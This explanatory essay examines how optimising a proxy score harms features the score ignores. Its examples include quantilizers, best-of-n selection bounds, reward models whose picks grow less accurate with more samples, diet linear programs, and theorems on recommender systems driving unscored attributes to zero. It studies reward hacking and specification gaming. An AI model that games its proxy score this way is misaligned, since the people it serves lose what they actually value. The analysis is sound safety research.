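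The guarantee also covers only losses, and hidden benefits can make the base distribution look safer than it is. Suppose half of ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and half have a hidden loss of 100. The average is zero, but even a 0.5-quantilizer could pick only actions from the losing half, for an average loss of 100. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proved that without an upper limit on hidden benefits, quantilizers have no useful guarantee. If hidden losses are limited and hidden benefits are not, either pure imitation or pure maximisation has a better worst case than a quantilizer.

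Carey then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with faulty scores. In one, a car driving between two hills was scored on how far right it was, and a maximiser stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish. In another, a hopping robot was scored on leaning forward, and the maximiser leaned until it fell over. The third was a pinball game in which the player could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball, which the designer wanted to prevent. Carey trained the quantilizers to imitate the best-scoring fraction of human demonstrations.

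The quantilizers did better than the maximisers at the true goal in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation of all the demonstrations, a 0.01-quantilizer did much better at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse at driving and pinball. Pinball was the only task in which the theory gave a guarantee. These results are good evidence against unrestricted maximisation, but much weaker evidence that a restricted search is better than no search.

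### A limit on total movement

The np limit applies to one outcome at a time. The KL divergence measures how far the whole distribution moves. It is the average, over selected candidates, of the logarithm of the factor by which selection multiplied each one's probability. Selection makes no candidate more than n times as likely, so the divergence cannot exceed ln n. Averaging over the winner's rank reduces this to ln n − (n − 1)/n, the formula OpenAI used, which gives about 12.8 nats for a million draws.

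Many papers have treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, showed that it is only an upper bound when the same answer can come up more than once. If a model has two equally likely answers, the best of a million draws is almost certainly the better one. Selection has doubled that answer's probability, so the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 12.8. The formula is accurate when every answer is so improbable that repeats are rare. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extended the bound to continuous outcomes and gave conditions under which it is exact. The formula is also exact for a continuous score with no ties, such as a weighted sum of normal traits, because selection then makes a candidate at quantile u of the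 score nuⁿ⁻¹ times as likely.

Michel Talagrand proved an inequality that converts the divergence into a distance. Let the base distribution be standard normal in any number of dimensions. Pair each selected candidate with an ordinary one, in the way that keeps the members of each pair as close together as possible, and let W be the root-mean-square distance between them. Then

W² ≤ 2 · KL.

For the best of a million, W is at most √(2 × 12.8), or about 5.1. This bound holds for any score and covers changes in spread as well as in averages. The average selected candidate is at most W from the average ordinary one, so the squared shifts in the average on each dimension sum to at most 5.1². A linear score produces a total shift of 4.9, close to the limit.

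The number of dimensions does not appear in the inequality because both sides add up across dimensions. Moving one normal dimension by m takes m²/2 nats, so moving a single dimension by 4.9 takes about 11.8 nats, as does moving each of 1,000 dimensions by 0.15. *Stability of Talagrand's Gaussian transport-entropy inequality via the Föllmer process* (2019) notes that this additivity extends the result to any number of dimensions.

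The inequality is closely related to the concentration of measure described earlier. According to *Transport Inequalities. A Survey* (2010), a distribution satisfies an inequality of Talagrand's type, possibly with a different constant, exactly when many independent copies of it concentrate as normal variables do. Concentrating this way means that, for any region holding at least half the probability, the chance of lying further than r from it is at most a constant times e<sup>−r²/C</sup>, with the same constants for any number of copies. Wherever such concentration holds, best-of-n can therefore move candidates only a limited distance, and adding dimensions does not raise that limit.

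Mroueh gives a version for a single quantity, which needs much weaker assumptions about the other dimensions. If a quantity has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, its average can move by at most √(2σ² · KL). Mroueh applies this to the reward, but the proof also works for a feature the reward ignores, such as answer length. For features with somewhat heavier tails, between normal and exponential, the bound has an additional term proportional to the KL divergence itself. Wrist strain in the earlier example is such a feature. Its bound is about 23 standard deviations and its actual shift is 16, so light tails alone do not keep the shift small.

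Each equal increase in the top score also takes more draws than the last. *Whether or Where?* (2026) calculates that, with normally distributed errors, a search that has made a million draws needs roughly 200 times as many to raise its top score by one standard deviation.

### Best-of-n in language models

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a theoretical analysis of how true quality changes when a language model generates n answers and a reward model chooses among them. It defines reward hacking in this setting as the existence of a threshold amount of selection beyond which the true reward is lower than at the threshold, even though the reward model's score and the KL divergence continue to rise.

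Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved how large the damage can be. They assume that the reward model has a mean squared error of ε² on ordinary answers. Picking the best of n answers can make a given answer up to n times as likely as it is in a single draw, so the mean squared error on selected answers can be up to nε². If the typical error on ordinary answers is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error on the best of 100 can be as high as 0.5. More draws also make it more likely that the candidates include a good answer. The bound on the loss therefore has one term that shrinks roughly as 1/n and another that grows as √n · ε, and the best n balances the two.

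They also proved that the loss does grow at about that rate in some unfavourable cases, where the errors are concentrated in rare answers that the reward model scores very highly. How often real reward models behave like this is an empirical question. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reached a more favourable result with different measures. They judged the reward model by how often it correctly picks the better of two ordinary answers, and the outcome by how often the chosen answer beats an ordinary one. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method that uses the same information, but they too found that it remains open to reward hacking when n is large.

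Experiments show that n does not have to be very large. *From Curiosity to Caution* used a reward model to choose among a small Llama model's answers to school mathematics questions. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers per question. On a set of harder and more varied reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

The normal formula cannot explain these declines. If correctness and score were jointly normal with a positive correlation, more selection would always increase correctness. *Whether or Where?* similarly shows that if the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus normal noise, the chance of choosing a wrong answer keeps falling as n grows, though slowly. So the scoring errors in these experiments must have depended on features of the answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* points to the known tendency of reward models to give higher scores to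 certain formats and surface patterns, which may be unrelated to correctness.

The declines are consistent with both general limits. A small model often gives wrong answers, so a rule that protects against rare outcomes does not exclude those answers. A fall in accuracy from 17% to 2% also requires only a small KL divergence, and picking the best of 512 draws allows up to 5.2 nats.

As a remedy, the researchers subtracted points from answers that were unlike the model's usual ones. On the mathematics questions, this kept accuracy at 81.1% with 512 answers. On the harder problems, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model gave 22.1%, compared with 1.7% for the reward model alone. This suggests that the reward model was choosing atypical answers, and that atypical answers were more likely to be wrong.

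These results bear on Russell's claim because they suggest that having many dimensions is not in itself dangerous when the search consists of independent random draws. In a space of many independent, light-tailed dimensions, most features are only weakly related to the score, so selection changes them little. Selection does move features that are strongly related to the score, especially among the highest scorers. Such features may be common in practice, since people often choose a proxy because it correlates with many things they care about, and some of these features will move in a direction people like.

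### Where the limits stop applying

The limits do not require the candidates to be independent of each other, only that each one, taken alone, is an ordinary draw. If the firm tests pairs of siblings, its applicants are no longer independent, but the winner is still at most n times as likely as a random applicant to have any given property. The limits fail when the search uses the scores of earlier candidates to decide which candidates to produce next.

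Repeated selection is the mildest case. Suppose a company picks the best of 1,000 answers, trains its model to reproduce the distribution of such winners exactly, and then repeats the process with the new model. The best of 1,000 winners, each the best of 1,000 draws, is the best of a million draws. After ten rounds, an answer is equivalent to the best of 10<sup>30</sup> draws from the original model, and its score is about 11.5 standard deviations above the original average. Breeders do something similar when they select in every generation.

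Selection can also compound within a single answer. If a system writes 20 sentences and picks the best of ten candidates for each, it examines only 200 sentences but can make a particular text up to 10<sup>20</sup> times as likely as it would be without selection. Beirami and colleagues report that selecting block by block generally achieves a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence to selecting among whole answers, with about a tenth as many candidates at each step. MIRI lists repeated decisions among the situations where quantilizers behave poorly, because a modest limit on each decision permits a very large change over the whole series.

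In directed search, the number of candidates no longer limits the KL divergence, but Talagrand's inequality still holds. A reinforcement learning run that ends 10 nats from a standard normal base has therefore moved at most √20, or about 4.5, standard deviations. Mroueh shows that, for a bounded reward and a large enough divergence, the optimal distribution for reinforcement learning under a KL limit is nearly the same as that of best-of-n with a matching n. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) works out how the two are related for long sequences. A company that measures the divergence and stops at a limit therefore keeps much of the protection that random sampling gives.

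Without such a limit, nothing keeps the search near ordinary candidates. A search that always ends at the same point in a continuous space has an infinite KL divergence from the base distribution, so the inequality allows any distance. Under random sampling, selecting on one feature changes the others little, even when a constraint forces trade-offs between them. If 1,000 interchangeable features share a fixed total, picking the best of a million candidates on one feature lowers each of the others by only about 0.005 standard deviations. A search that can reach the edge of what the constraint allows can give the whole total to that one feature, leaving none for the others.

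## Why the best point on a linear score lies at a corner

Linear programming is a directed search that leads to the edge of what its constraints allow. The search is over quantities, such as servings of different foods. The score is a weighted sum of those quantities, such as total cost, and each constraint limits another weighted sum, such as the iron in the diet. The options that satisfy every constraint make up the *feasible region*.

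### Beans and squash

Wallingford and Masters (2025), in *Least-cost diets to teach optimization and consumer behavior*, give an example small enough to draw. A woman lives on black beans and butternut squash. She needs enough iron and vitamin A, though not too much of either, at the lowest cost. If she eats x servings of beans and y servings of squash a day, she pays 0.36x + 0.51y dollars, and her constraints are

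18 ≤ 2.71x + 0.98y ≤ 45 (milligrams of iron)

700 ≤ 745y ≤ 3,000 (micrograms of vitamin A).

Each of the four limits is a straight line on a graph, and together they enclose a parallelogram. All diets with the same cost lie on another straight line. Lowering the cost slides that line towards the origin without turning it, and the last part of the parallelogram it touches is a corner.

| Corner | Beans | Squash | Cost | Calories |
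|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least iron, least vitamin A | 6.30 | 0.94 | $2.75 | 878 |
| Least iron, most vitamin A | 5.19 | 4.03 | $3.92 | 928 |
| Most iron, least vitamin A | 16.27 | 0.94 | $6.33 | 2,174 |
| Most iron, most vitamin A | 15.15 | 4.03 | $7.51 | 2,223 |

The cheapest diet costs $2.75 a day but would slowly starve her, because it provides fewer than the roughly 2,330 calories she needs. Calories appear in neither the score nor the constraints. Like the score, they are a weighted sum of the amounts of the two foods, so their minimum is also at a corner, in this case the same one. The cheapest diet therefore has the fewest calories of any diet in the parallelogram, which is the behaviour Russell described.

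### The proof

A corner is a feasible point that is not a mixture of two other feasible points. The midpoint of a side of the parallelogram is a mixture of that side's two ends, so it is not a corner.

For any linear score on a bounded, flat-sided region, at least one of the best points is a corner. A short University of Cambridge proof of this theorem starts at any best point and moves to a corner without lowering the score.

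Suppose x is a best point but not a corner. Then x lies strictly between two other feasible points, so we can choose a nonzero step d such that x + d and x − d are both feasible. If c is the list of weights in the score, these two moves change the score by c·d and −c·d. Unless c·d is zero, one of them raises the score, which is impossible because x is a best point. So the score is constant along the line through x in the direction of d.

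Because the region is bounded, moving along the line from x must eventually reach a constraint that blocks further movement. Any constraint that x met exactly is still met exactly, because a line that crossed it would have left the region on one side of x. The new point scores as well as x and meets at least one more constraint exactly. If it is not a corner, the same step can be repeated from there. The number of constraints is finite, so the process must end, and it can end only at a corner.

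Without the bound, there may be no best point. In *The Diet Problem Revisited*, Smith (1961) described a diet model with minimum requirements but no maximum, and remarked that anyone who used it to gain weight could do so without limit.

The theorem doesn't rule out other best points. Brown University's *Lecture 5* (2022) gives the extreme case, where the score equals 1 everywhere and so every feasible point is a best point.

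In 1947, the mathematician George Dantzig used this theorem to design a search called the simplex method. It starts at one corner, moves along an edge to a neighbouring corner with a better score, and repeats until no neighbour is better. A linear score on a flat-sided region has no local peak lower than the overall best, so the final corner has the best score in the whole region.

### How many variables end at a limit

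With n variables, each with its own lower and upper limit, and m further constraints, every corner has at least n − m variables at a limit.

The rule holds because it takes n independent equations to fix a point in n dimensions. With fewer, we could move both ways along some direction, so the point would not be a corner. Each constraint that the point meets exactly supplies one equation. The constraints other than the variables' own limits supply at most m equations, so those limits must supply at least n − m. A two-sided constraint, such as the one on iron, counts only once, because no diet can be at both the minimum and the maximum. The rule also holds for variables that have only a lower limit.

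*Theory of Linear Programming*, a textbook chapter, has a convenient example with five variables, none of which may be negative, and two equations:

x₁ + 5x₂ + 3x₃ + 4x₄ + 6x₅ = 14

x₂ + 3x₃ + 5x₄ + 6x₅ = 7.

The point (0, 2, 0, 1, 0) is a corner, and three of its five values are zero. Lecture notes from Queen Mary University of London prove that with m equations, a corner has at most m values above zero. If a point has more, those values can always be adjusted together so that the equations still hold. The point is then a mixture of two others, so it is not a corner.

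This rule nearly proves Russell's remark. If the score depends on only k of the variables, at most k of the variables at a limit are scored, so at least n − m − k of the ignored variables are at a limit. With 1,000 variables, 20 further constraints and a score that depends on 10 variables, every corner has at least 970 ignored variables at a limit. By contrast, choosing the best of a million random draws can shift at most 23 independent dimensions by one standard deviation or more.

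The rule forces many variables to zero only when variables greatly outnumber constraints. *Optimized Diet*, another textbook chapter, describes a restaurant that must add vegetables to each dish to supply enough vitamin A, vitamin C and fibre. The cheapest solution is 9.5 grams of carrot, 38 grams of cabbage and 290 grams of pickled cucumber, which the owner found in the cellar and probably cannot sell. With three foods and three requirements, the rule does not guarantee that any food will be at zero. The solution uses all three, but the dish is still very odd.

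### Stigler's diet

In 1945 the economist George Stigler used a list of 77 foods to look for the cheapest diet that would supply enough of nine nutrients, including calories. Here n is 77 and m is 9, so a corner uses at most nine foods and leaves out at least 68.

Stigler had no exact method. As the blog Conversable Economist recounts, he discarded foods that some combination of others beat in every respect, which cut the list to nine, and then experimented. *The "Stigler Gap"* (Locks, 1980) lists the resulting diet for 1939 prices, which cost $39.93 a year: 370 pounds of wheat flour, 285 pounds of dried navy beans, 111 pounds of cabbage, 23 pounds of spinach and 57 cans of evaporated milk. This works out to about a pound of flour and three-quarters of a pound of dried beans a day.

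Two years later Jack Laderman, of the US National Bureau of Standards, used the problem to test the simplex method. Nine clerks with desk calculators took about 120 man-days to find the optimal diet. It cost $39.69 a year, 24 cents less than Stigler's, and replaced his evaporated milk with beef liver. Both diets used five of the 77 foods.

A corner of this problem has at most nine positive quantities among the 77 foods and the nine nutrient surpluses, and there are about 460 billion ways to choose nine quantities from 86. The clerks could examine only a tiny fraction of them. But the simplex method examines only corners, so it is at an edge from its first step. The objection that real searches cover too little of the option space to reach its edge therefore fails here, though it is strong for random sampling.

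Stigler wrote that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone". Dieticians of the time had designed low-cost diets that were two or three times as expensive as his, and he attributed the difference to palatability, variety and the prestige of certain foods, none of which his score included.

### Dantzig's diet

Dantzig later tried the method on himself. In the early 1950s, while he was working at the RAND Corporation, his doctor told him to lose weight. He thought the trouble with diets was hunger, so he tried to maximise how full he would feel on fewer than 1,500 calories a day. His proxy for fullness was the weight of the food minus the weight of its water. He entered data on more than 500 foods into an IBM 701 computer, and his wife Anne agreed to cook whatever diet it produced. *Conversable Economist* reprints his 1990 account.

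The menu for the first evening was a little weird but conceivable, apart from 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig found that his data listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water in it, so the whole of every gallon counted towards fullness. He decided that vinegar was not a food and removed it.

The next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. Dantzig dissolved four in a cup of hot water for breakfast and had to spit it out because it was pure brine. He asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements had no limit on salt, and the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much of it. Dantzig limited himself to three cubes a day. By his account, this was how upper bounds on variables entered linear programming.

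The third menu called for two pounds of bran. Anne said that Dantzig might not reach the hospital if he ate that much, so they limited bran as well. The next menu was almost the same, but with two pounds of blackstrap molasses instead of bran. Anne then took over and designed her own diet, using some good ideas from the computer's menus, and Dantzig lost 22 pounds.

The details vary between tellings. In an interview in *George Dantzig*, a profile by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, Dantzig spoke of a couple of gallons of vinegar and a limit of two cubes. The smaller amount of vinegar is easier to believe, because vinegar has roughly 200 calories a litre and a limit of 1,500 calories would allow about two gallons. *Optimized Diet* says only that the truth of the story "is not entirely out of the question".

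The vinegar and the bouillon cubes illustrate different failures. Vinegar scored well only because of an error in the data. It is about 95% water, and with the correct water content it would have added almost nothing to the total. The cubes were scored correctly, since they really are dry and low in calories. But their salt was an unscored dimension with no limit on it, and it rose with every cube until the diet would probably have killed him. Only the cubes therefore support the worry about ignored features, though people who tell stories about foolish computers often confuse the two failures.

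The counting rule also explains why the repairs worked so poorly. A cap on bran limits a single variable, so it adds nothing to m, and at least n − m foods must still be at a limit, though that limit may now be the cap. The optimum moves to another corner, where some of the foods that dominated the old menu are at their caps and a close substitute, such as molasses, makes up the shortfall. A limit on total salt would have been a better repair than a limit on bouillon cubes, because it would have excluded every dangerously salty menu, whichever food the salt came from.

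Locks's own diet, for a man shopping in Oklahoma in 1976, shows what happens when every food has a cap. Locks considered 392 foods, with limits on 11 nutrients and a maximum of 90 servings of each food a month, or one per meal. The cheapest diet cost $15.55 a month. It left out 372 foods and included 90 servings each of brown sugar, white sugar and margarine. Because Locks allowed only whole servings, the solution need not be an exact corner of the linear problem, but it resembles one, since only bread, mayonnaise, pinto beans and cabbage were more than three servings from either 0 or 90. Locks then added rules about taste, such as a minimum number of meals between servings of the same food and at least 60 servings of meat, poultry or fish. The new diet had 68 foods and cost more than twice as much.

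### When ignored variables tie

Russell's claim fails for an ignored variable that appears in no constraint except its own limits. Every value of such a variable gives the same score, as in the earlier example of the square, so the value returned depends on the solver, the software that carries out the search.

A support-forum thread started by Taejoon, *Determine the solution from the optimal facet in LP*, gives a very small example, in which the problem is to minimise y when x and y both lie between 0 and 1. The best value of y is 0, and x can be anything in that range. Gurobi, a company that makes solvers, replied that its software will normally return a corner, where x is 0 or 1, but with other settings will return x = ½.

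The difference comes from the route the search takes. *Degeneracy in interior point methods* (Güler et al.) contrasts the simplex method, which moves from corner to corner, with interior-point methods, which travel through the inside of the region and only approach its boundary. Many interior-point methods converge to the analytic centre of the tied set, the point that maximises the sum of the logarithms of the distances to the remaining constraints. In the example, that sum is log x + log(1 − x), which is largest at x = ½.

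Users often never see this central answer. Gurobi's *Barrier Logging* describes a further step called crossover, which converts an interior-point solution into a corner and begins by pushing variables to their bounds. Crossover thus sets unconstrained variables to extreme values, almost exactly as Russell says, but for reasons unconnected with the score. In *Interior point and dual simplex gave different results*, Devin063 (2019) asked on an IBM forum how to get a single definite solution. Another user replied that different algorithms should be expected to find different solutions when several are optimal.

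The simplex method also doesn't need to move a free variable. The textbook version starts with the variables at zero and changes a variable only if that improves the score. Changing a free variable never does, so it stays at zero, which happens to be its lower limit.

With many free variables, neither kind of solver returns an ordinary candidate. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, and a random candidate has an independent, uniformly distributed value between 0 and 1 on each. Random candidates lie in a thin shell about 9.1 from the centre, while a corner is 15.8 from the centre and the interior-point answer is at the centre. The solver would have to break ties at random to return an ordinary candidate, as best-of-n sampling in effect does when a feature is independent of the score.

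The exemption for free variables is also fragile. If the problem is to minimise y + 0.000001x, the only solution has x = 0. In a linear program, even a tiny weight in the score sends a variable to its limit if nothing opposes it. With random sampling, a correlation of 0.000001 would have no noticeable effect. The next section therefore considers how many real features are free of trade-offs.

Near-ties are common even where exact ties are not. Smith's model minimised calories subject to minimum amounts of eight nutrients. The best diet had four foods: 14 ounces of haddock, 40 lettuce leaves, 1.4 cups of turnip tops and slightly less than half a cup of wheat germ. It supplied 349.06 calories a day, with seven times the required vitamin C. The second-best diet supplied 349.28 calories, and it had 66 lettuce leaves and some cabbage in place of the wheat germ. Nobody knows the calorie content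 of a lettuce leaf precisely enough to tell which diet has fewer calories. A strict maximiser must still take the first diet, but a dieter who would accept 0.1% more calories could choose between them on taste.

### Is a corner strange?

An option can be at a corner, with nearly all its variables at a limit, and still be ordinary. A shopper who buys 30 products from a supermarket that stocks 20,000 is at the lower limit on 19,970 of them. Stigler's optimal diet left out 72 of 77 foods, but many people eat only a few foods from such a list on a given day. His diet was strange because it contained so much flour and beans and never changed.

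Some descriptions turn every option into a corner. Suppose the firm from the earlier sections has ten applicants for its receptionist's job and may choose among them by lottery. An option is now a list of ten probabilities that add up to 1. Hiring any one applicant for certain is a corner of this region, with nine probabilities at zero, and this is as true of the dullest applicant as of the oddest. (Policies in reinforcement learning can be corners in a similar sense.)

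Other changes of description create or remove corners. In the triangle where x and y are at least zero and x + y is at most 1, the midpoint of the sloping side is a mixture of the two ends, so it is not a corner. If we describe the same options by the square roots of x and y, the triangle becomes a quarter of a disc and the sloping side becomes an arc. Every point on the arc now counts as a corner, because none is a mixture of two other points in the quarter disc.

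Being at a limit is more robust. The option with the most x has the least y in both descriptions, because taking square roots doesn't change which value is lowest. But even this depends on which features we list. At the corner (1, 0) of the unit square, both x and y are at a limit, while their sum is in the middle of its range. An argument that selection produces extremes therefore has to name a feature that somebody has a reason to care about, such as salt or calories, rather than just show that the solution is a corner.

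The theorem also holds if the score is convex, meaning that each extra unit of something is worth at least as much as the last, but it can fail if the score is strictly concave, so that returns diminish. For example, if x can be anything from 0 to 1, the score x − x² peaks at x = ½. The optimisation software maker FICO notes that problems with quadratic scores generally have solutions on a face of the feasible region rather than at a corner.

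Many things that people want have diminishing returns. A score that reflects this can keep the features it includes away from their limits, but it doesn't protect the features it ignores. Suppose the score is √x + √y, and x, y and an ignored feature z are all at least zero and add up to at most 1. The best option sets x and y to 1/2 each, midway between their limits, and leaves z at zero.

The variance of the widget factory's output was another ignored feature. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* notes that any score peaking at an ordinary value curves downwards around it, and this curvature penalises variation.

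Diet models have produced less strange diets as nutritionists have added constraints. When Wallingford and Masters require the woman in their example to get exactly 2,330 calories, and also let her eat corn flour, the cheapest diet is 4.82 servings of corn, 1.14 of beans and 0.94 of squash. It costs $2.48, less than the diet that would have starved her, because corn is a cheap source of both iron and calories. This diet is also a corner, with three foods and three requirements met exactly. Indigenous peoples of the Americas have relied on the same combination for centuries and call it the three sisters. Wallingford and Masters's full model has 21 lower bounds and 16 upper bounds on 22 nutrients, plus the calorie requirement. The counting rule therefore allows up to 23 foods, and students can imagine eating the resulting diet.

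A menu that looks normal can still be extreme in ways a diner wouldn't notice. INFORMS's *Updated Study Shows Baseline Annual Diet Costs Less for Women Than Men* (2000) reports a modern version of Stigler's calculation. One of its diets, at $1.47 a day, includes bananas, orange, cabbage, carrot, potato, peanut butter, and pork and beans, and covers all six of the US government's food groups. But the researchers' diets exceeded the upper limit for manganese and fell short on copper and polyunsaturated fatty acids. A linear program's solution always satisfies its constraints, so the model presumably had no limits on these nutrients.

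## Shared budgets, and when an extreme is harmful

The theorem about corners requires a linear score and a flat-sided region, but the ignored feature z also fell to zero in the example with the curved score √x + √y. This happened because x + y + z was limited, so any amount of z left less room for x and y.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied budgets of this kind in general. In their model, L numbers called attributes describe the state of the world. Each attribute measures something people care about, and people's true utility U rises with every attribute. An AI system maximises a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. Each attribute has a lower limit, and a state s is feasible only if its cost C(s) is at most zero. C is continuous and rises with every attribute, so all the attributes share one budget.

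### Why every unscored attribute falls

Their Theorem 1 concerns a proxy that rises with each attribute it includes. If the search converges to a state that maximizes this proxy, every unscored attribute is at its lower limit in that state.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the search has converged to s, but some unscored attribute is still above its lower limit. Lowering that attribute slightly leaves the proxy unchanged, because the proxy does not depend on it, and brings C below zero. Since C is continuous, the system can then raise one of the scored attributes a little without going over budget. That raises the proxy, so s did not have the highest proxy score.

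The proof does not involve probability, so it holds whether or not any distribution has heavy tails. The score and the boundary of the feasible region can both be curved. The exchange rate does not matter either, because a strict maximiser would remove an attribute entirely even if that freed only a trillionth of the budget. Neth points out that the proof never uses the true utility, so the result also holds when people care only about x and the proxy measures only y.

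Theorem 1 is a little stronger than the counting rule for linear programs. With a single shared constraint, the counting rule implies that at least L − J − 1 of the ignored variables are at a limit, upper or lower. Theorem 1 implies that all L − J of them are at the lower limit.

The argument requires the search to converge. Suppose x uses 1 − e<sup>−x</sup> units of the budget, which never reaches 1 however large x becomes, as might be roughly true of copies of a computer file. If each unit of y uses one unit and the budget is 1.5, the system can keep raising x forever while y stays at 0.5, so the search never converges.

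### A recommender system with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers score only revenue and engagement.

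Let the lower limits be zero. The best possible state has all four attributes at 5, for a total of 20. The proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are each √50, or about 7.1, and the other two are zero, for a total of about 14.1. By symmetry, any other pair of scored attributes gives the same total. Scoring only one attribute gives a total of 10, and scoring three gives about 17.3.

Whether 14.1 is a loss depends on where the system started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine it starting with a random or chronological ranking, which is good for diversity and well-being. Suppose diversity and well-being start at 7 each and fall together, while revenue and engagement use the budget this frees.

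| Diversity and well-being (each) | Revenue and engagement (each) | Proxy | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 1 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 0 | 7.1 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Maximising the proxy helps at first, because the scored attributes are the ones neglected at the start. It does harm past the middle of the table, mostly near the end. The final step raises the proxy by 1% and lowers the true total by 12%. A system that stopped at 99% of the highest proxy score could leave the true total at 16, so the amount of harm depends heavily on how hard the system optimises, which a later section discusses.

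### Attributes that are free or useful

The whole proof depends on the assumption that every attribute uses resources. If lowering an attribute frees no resources, the system gains nothing by lowering it, and the attribute's final value depends on how the search breaks ties.

Giving part of the shared budget to an unscored attribute can even raise the score. Suppose a farm manager scores only the harvest, and leaving a fraction f of the land fallow restores the soil, so that the harvest is (1 − f)(1 + 3f). The harvest is 1 with no fallow land and peaks at about 1.33 when f = 1/3. The manager will therefore leave a third of the land fallow, which also benefits any birds that nest there, although the manager doesn't score them.

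The argument behind Theorem 1 covers this case with a small change. At the highest proxy score, the unscored attributes must be at whatever levels minimise the resources needed to provide the scored ones, because otherwise the system could use the savings to raise the score. For an attribute that only uses up resources, that level is the lower limit. For fallow land it is a third, so the manager would plough up anything beyond that. This level can change, so the birds are safe only while the manager has no substitute for what the fallow land does. If the farm starts using a fertiliser that doubles the yield whether or not the land has rested, the harvest becomes 2(1 − f), and the best amount of fallow land is none.

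Few of the things that people make or maintain are likely to use no resources at all. Safety inspections take time, parks take up land, and a patient answer usually takes longer than a curt one. Features that are only a matter of arrangement, such as the colour of a car, come closer to using none. One paint is still probably slightly cheaper than the rest, and a manufacturer strictly minimising costs would use it on every car, but that paint might be grey, which is not an extreme colour.

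Whether two things share a budget also depends on what the system controls. A program that plans routes for delivery vans cannot close a park to save fuel. Neth accepts that a lack of control might keep unscored features from falling, but thinks it unwise to count on this. *Review of 'But exactly how complex and fragile?'*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that with enough control the competition becomes general, because making the world decent for people takes resources that would serve most goals better if used for something else. This is plausible for a system that can reassign land, energy and labour. For narrower systems, one has to check which resources they can move.

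### Variance under a modest target

Theorem 1 can apply even to a score with an ordinary target, such as the widget factory's score of −(v − 15)², although this score stops rising once output reaches 15. Once the average output is 15, the expected score is minus the variance, so reliability is a scored attribute, although nobody meant to score it. The theorem then applies if more reliability always uses some of the budget and reliability is never perfect.

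Suppose the variance of the factory's output is 4/R when it spends R units of resources on spare machines, inspections and backup suppliers. An ordinary factory spends one unit, and its output has a standard deviation of two widgets. An AI system with 100 units will spend them all and reduce the standard deviation to 0.2. The last 90 units raise the expected score only from −0.4 to −0.04, but spending them takes them away from other uses.

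A standard deviation of 0.2 widgets is harmless in itself, even though it may be lower than any normal factory has ever reached. The harm comes from what the factory gives up to achieve it. A small penalty on resource use limits this harm. If the score also subtracts 0.01 for each unit used, the best R is 20, which leaves 80 units for other purposes. So a modest target can be fairly safe, provided the designer penalizes the resources used to meet it.

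### When the lower limit is a bad place to be

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the state in Theorem 1 "may not even be suboptimal". For example, suppose the recommender's budget limits the sum of the four attributes to 20, instead of the sum of their squares. Scoring revenue and engagement still drives diversity and well-being to zero, but the total is 20, the highest possible. The original version had a loss because each additional unit of an attribute used more of the budget than the last. Raising revenue from 6 to 7 used 13 units of the budget, while the first unit of diversity would have used one.

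Their Theorem 2 gives a condition under which ignoring an attribute can be disastrous. The condition, called compactness, is that for every u, the set of states that are within budget and have a true utility of at least u is closed and bounded, leaving the lower limits aside. Moving far enough in any direction then leads either over budget or to a utility below u. If the condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy, the system will end up with a utility of u or less, however low u is, provided that the lower limit of some unscored attribute is low enough. If the condition fails, the system can push some incomplete proxy to its maximum while utility keeps returning to a fixed level.

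Compactness leads to disaster because the states within budget that have a utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set, so one of them has the highest proxy score in the set. From that state, the system can lower an unscored attribute and use the freed budget to raise a scored one, as in the proof of Theorem 1. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state in the set, so its utility must be below u. A system that keeps raising the proxy must therefore eventually leave the set.

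Neth's example has two features, happiness x and beauty y, with the constraint 2<sup>x</sup> + 2<sup>y</sup> ≤ 20. True utility is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. The best state has both features at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. The true utility of the state that maximizes the proxy depends on how far beauty can fall.

| Lower limit on beauty | Final happiness | Final total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
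| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Moving the limit from 0 to −100 adds only 0.07 to the score and lowers the total by about 100. The recommender behaves differently, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as a case of Theorem 2. Negative diversity would use up budget instead of releasing it, because the square of a negative number is positive. The total stays at 14.1 however low the limits are.

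Compactness tends to hold when returns diminish or costs rise. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra utility from a small increase in it divided by the extra cost. Compactness holds if utility and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, the sensitivities fall towards zero as the attributes grow, and the cost of another unit never drops below some fixed amount.

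### Neth's objections and his alternative

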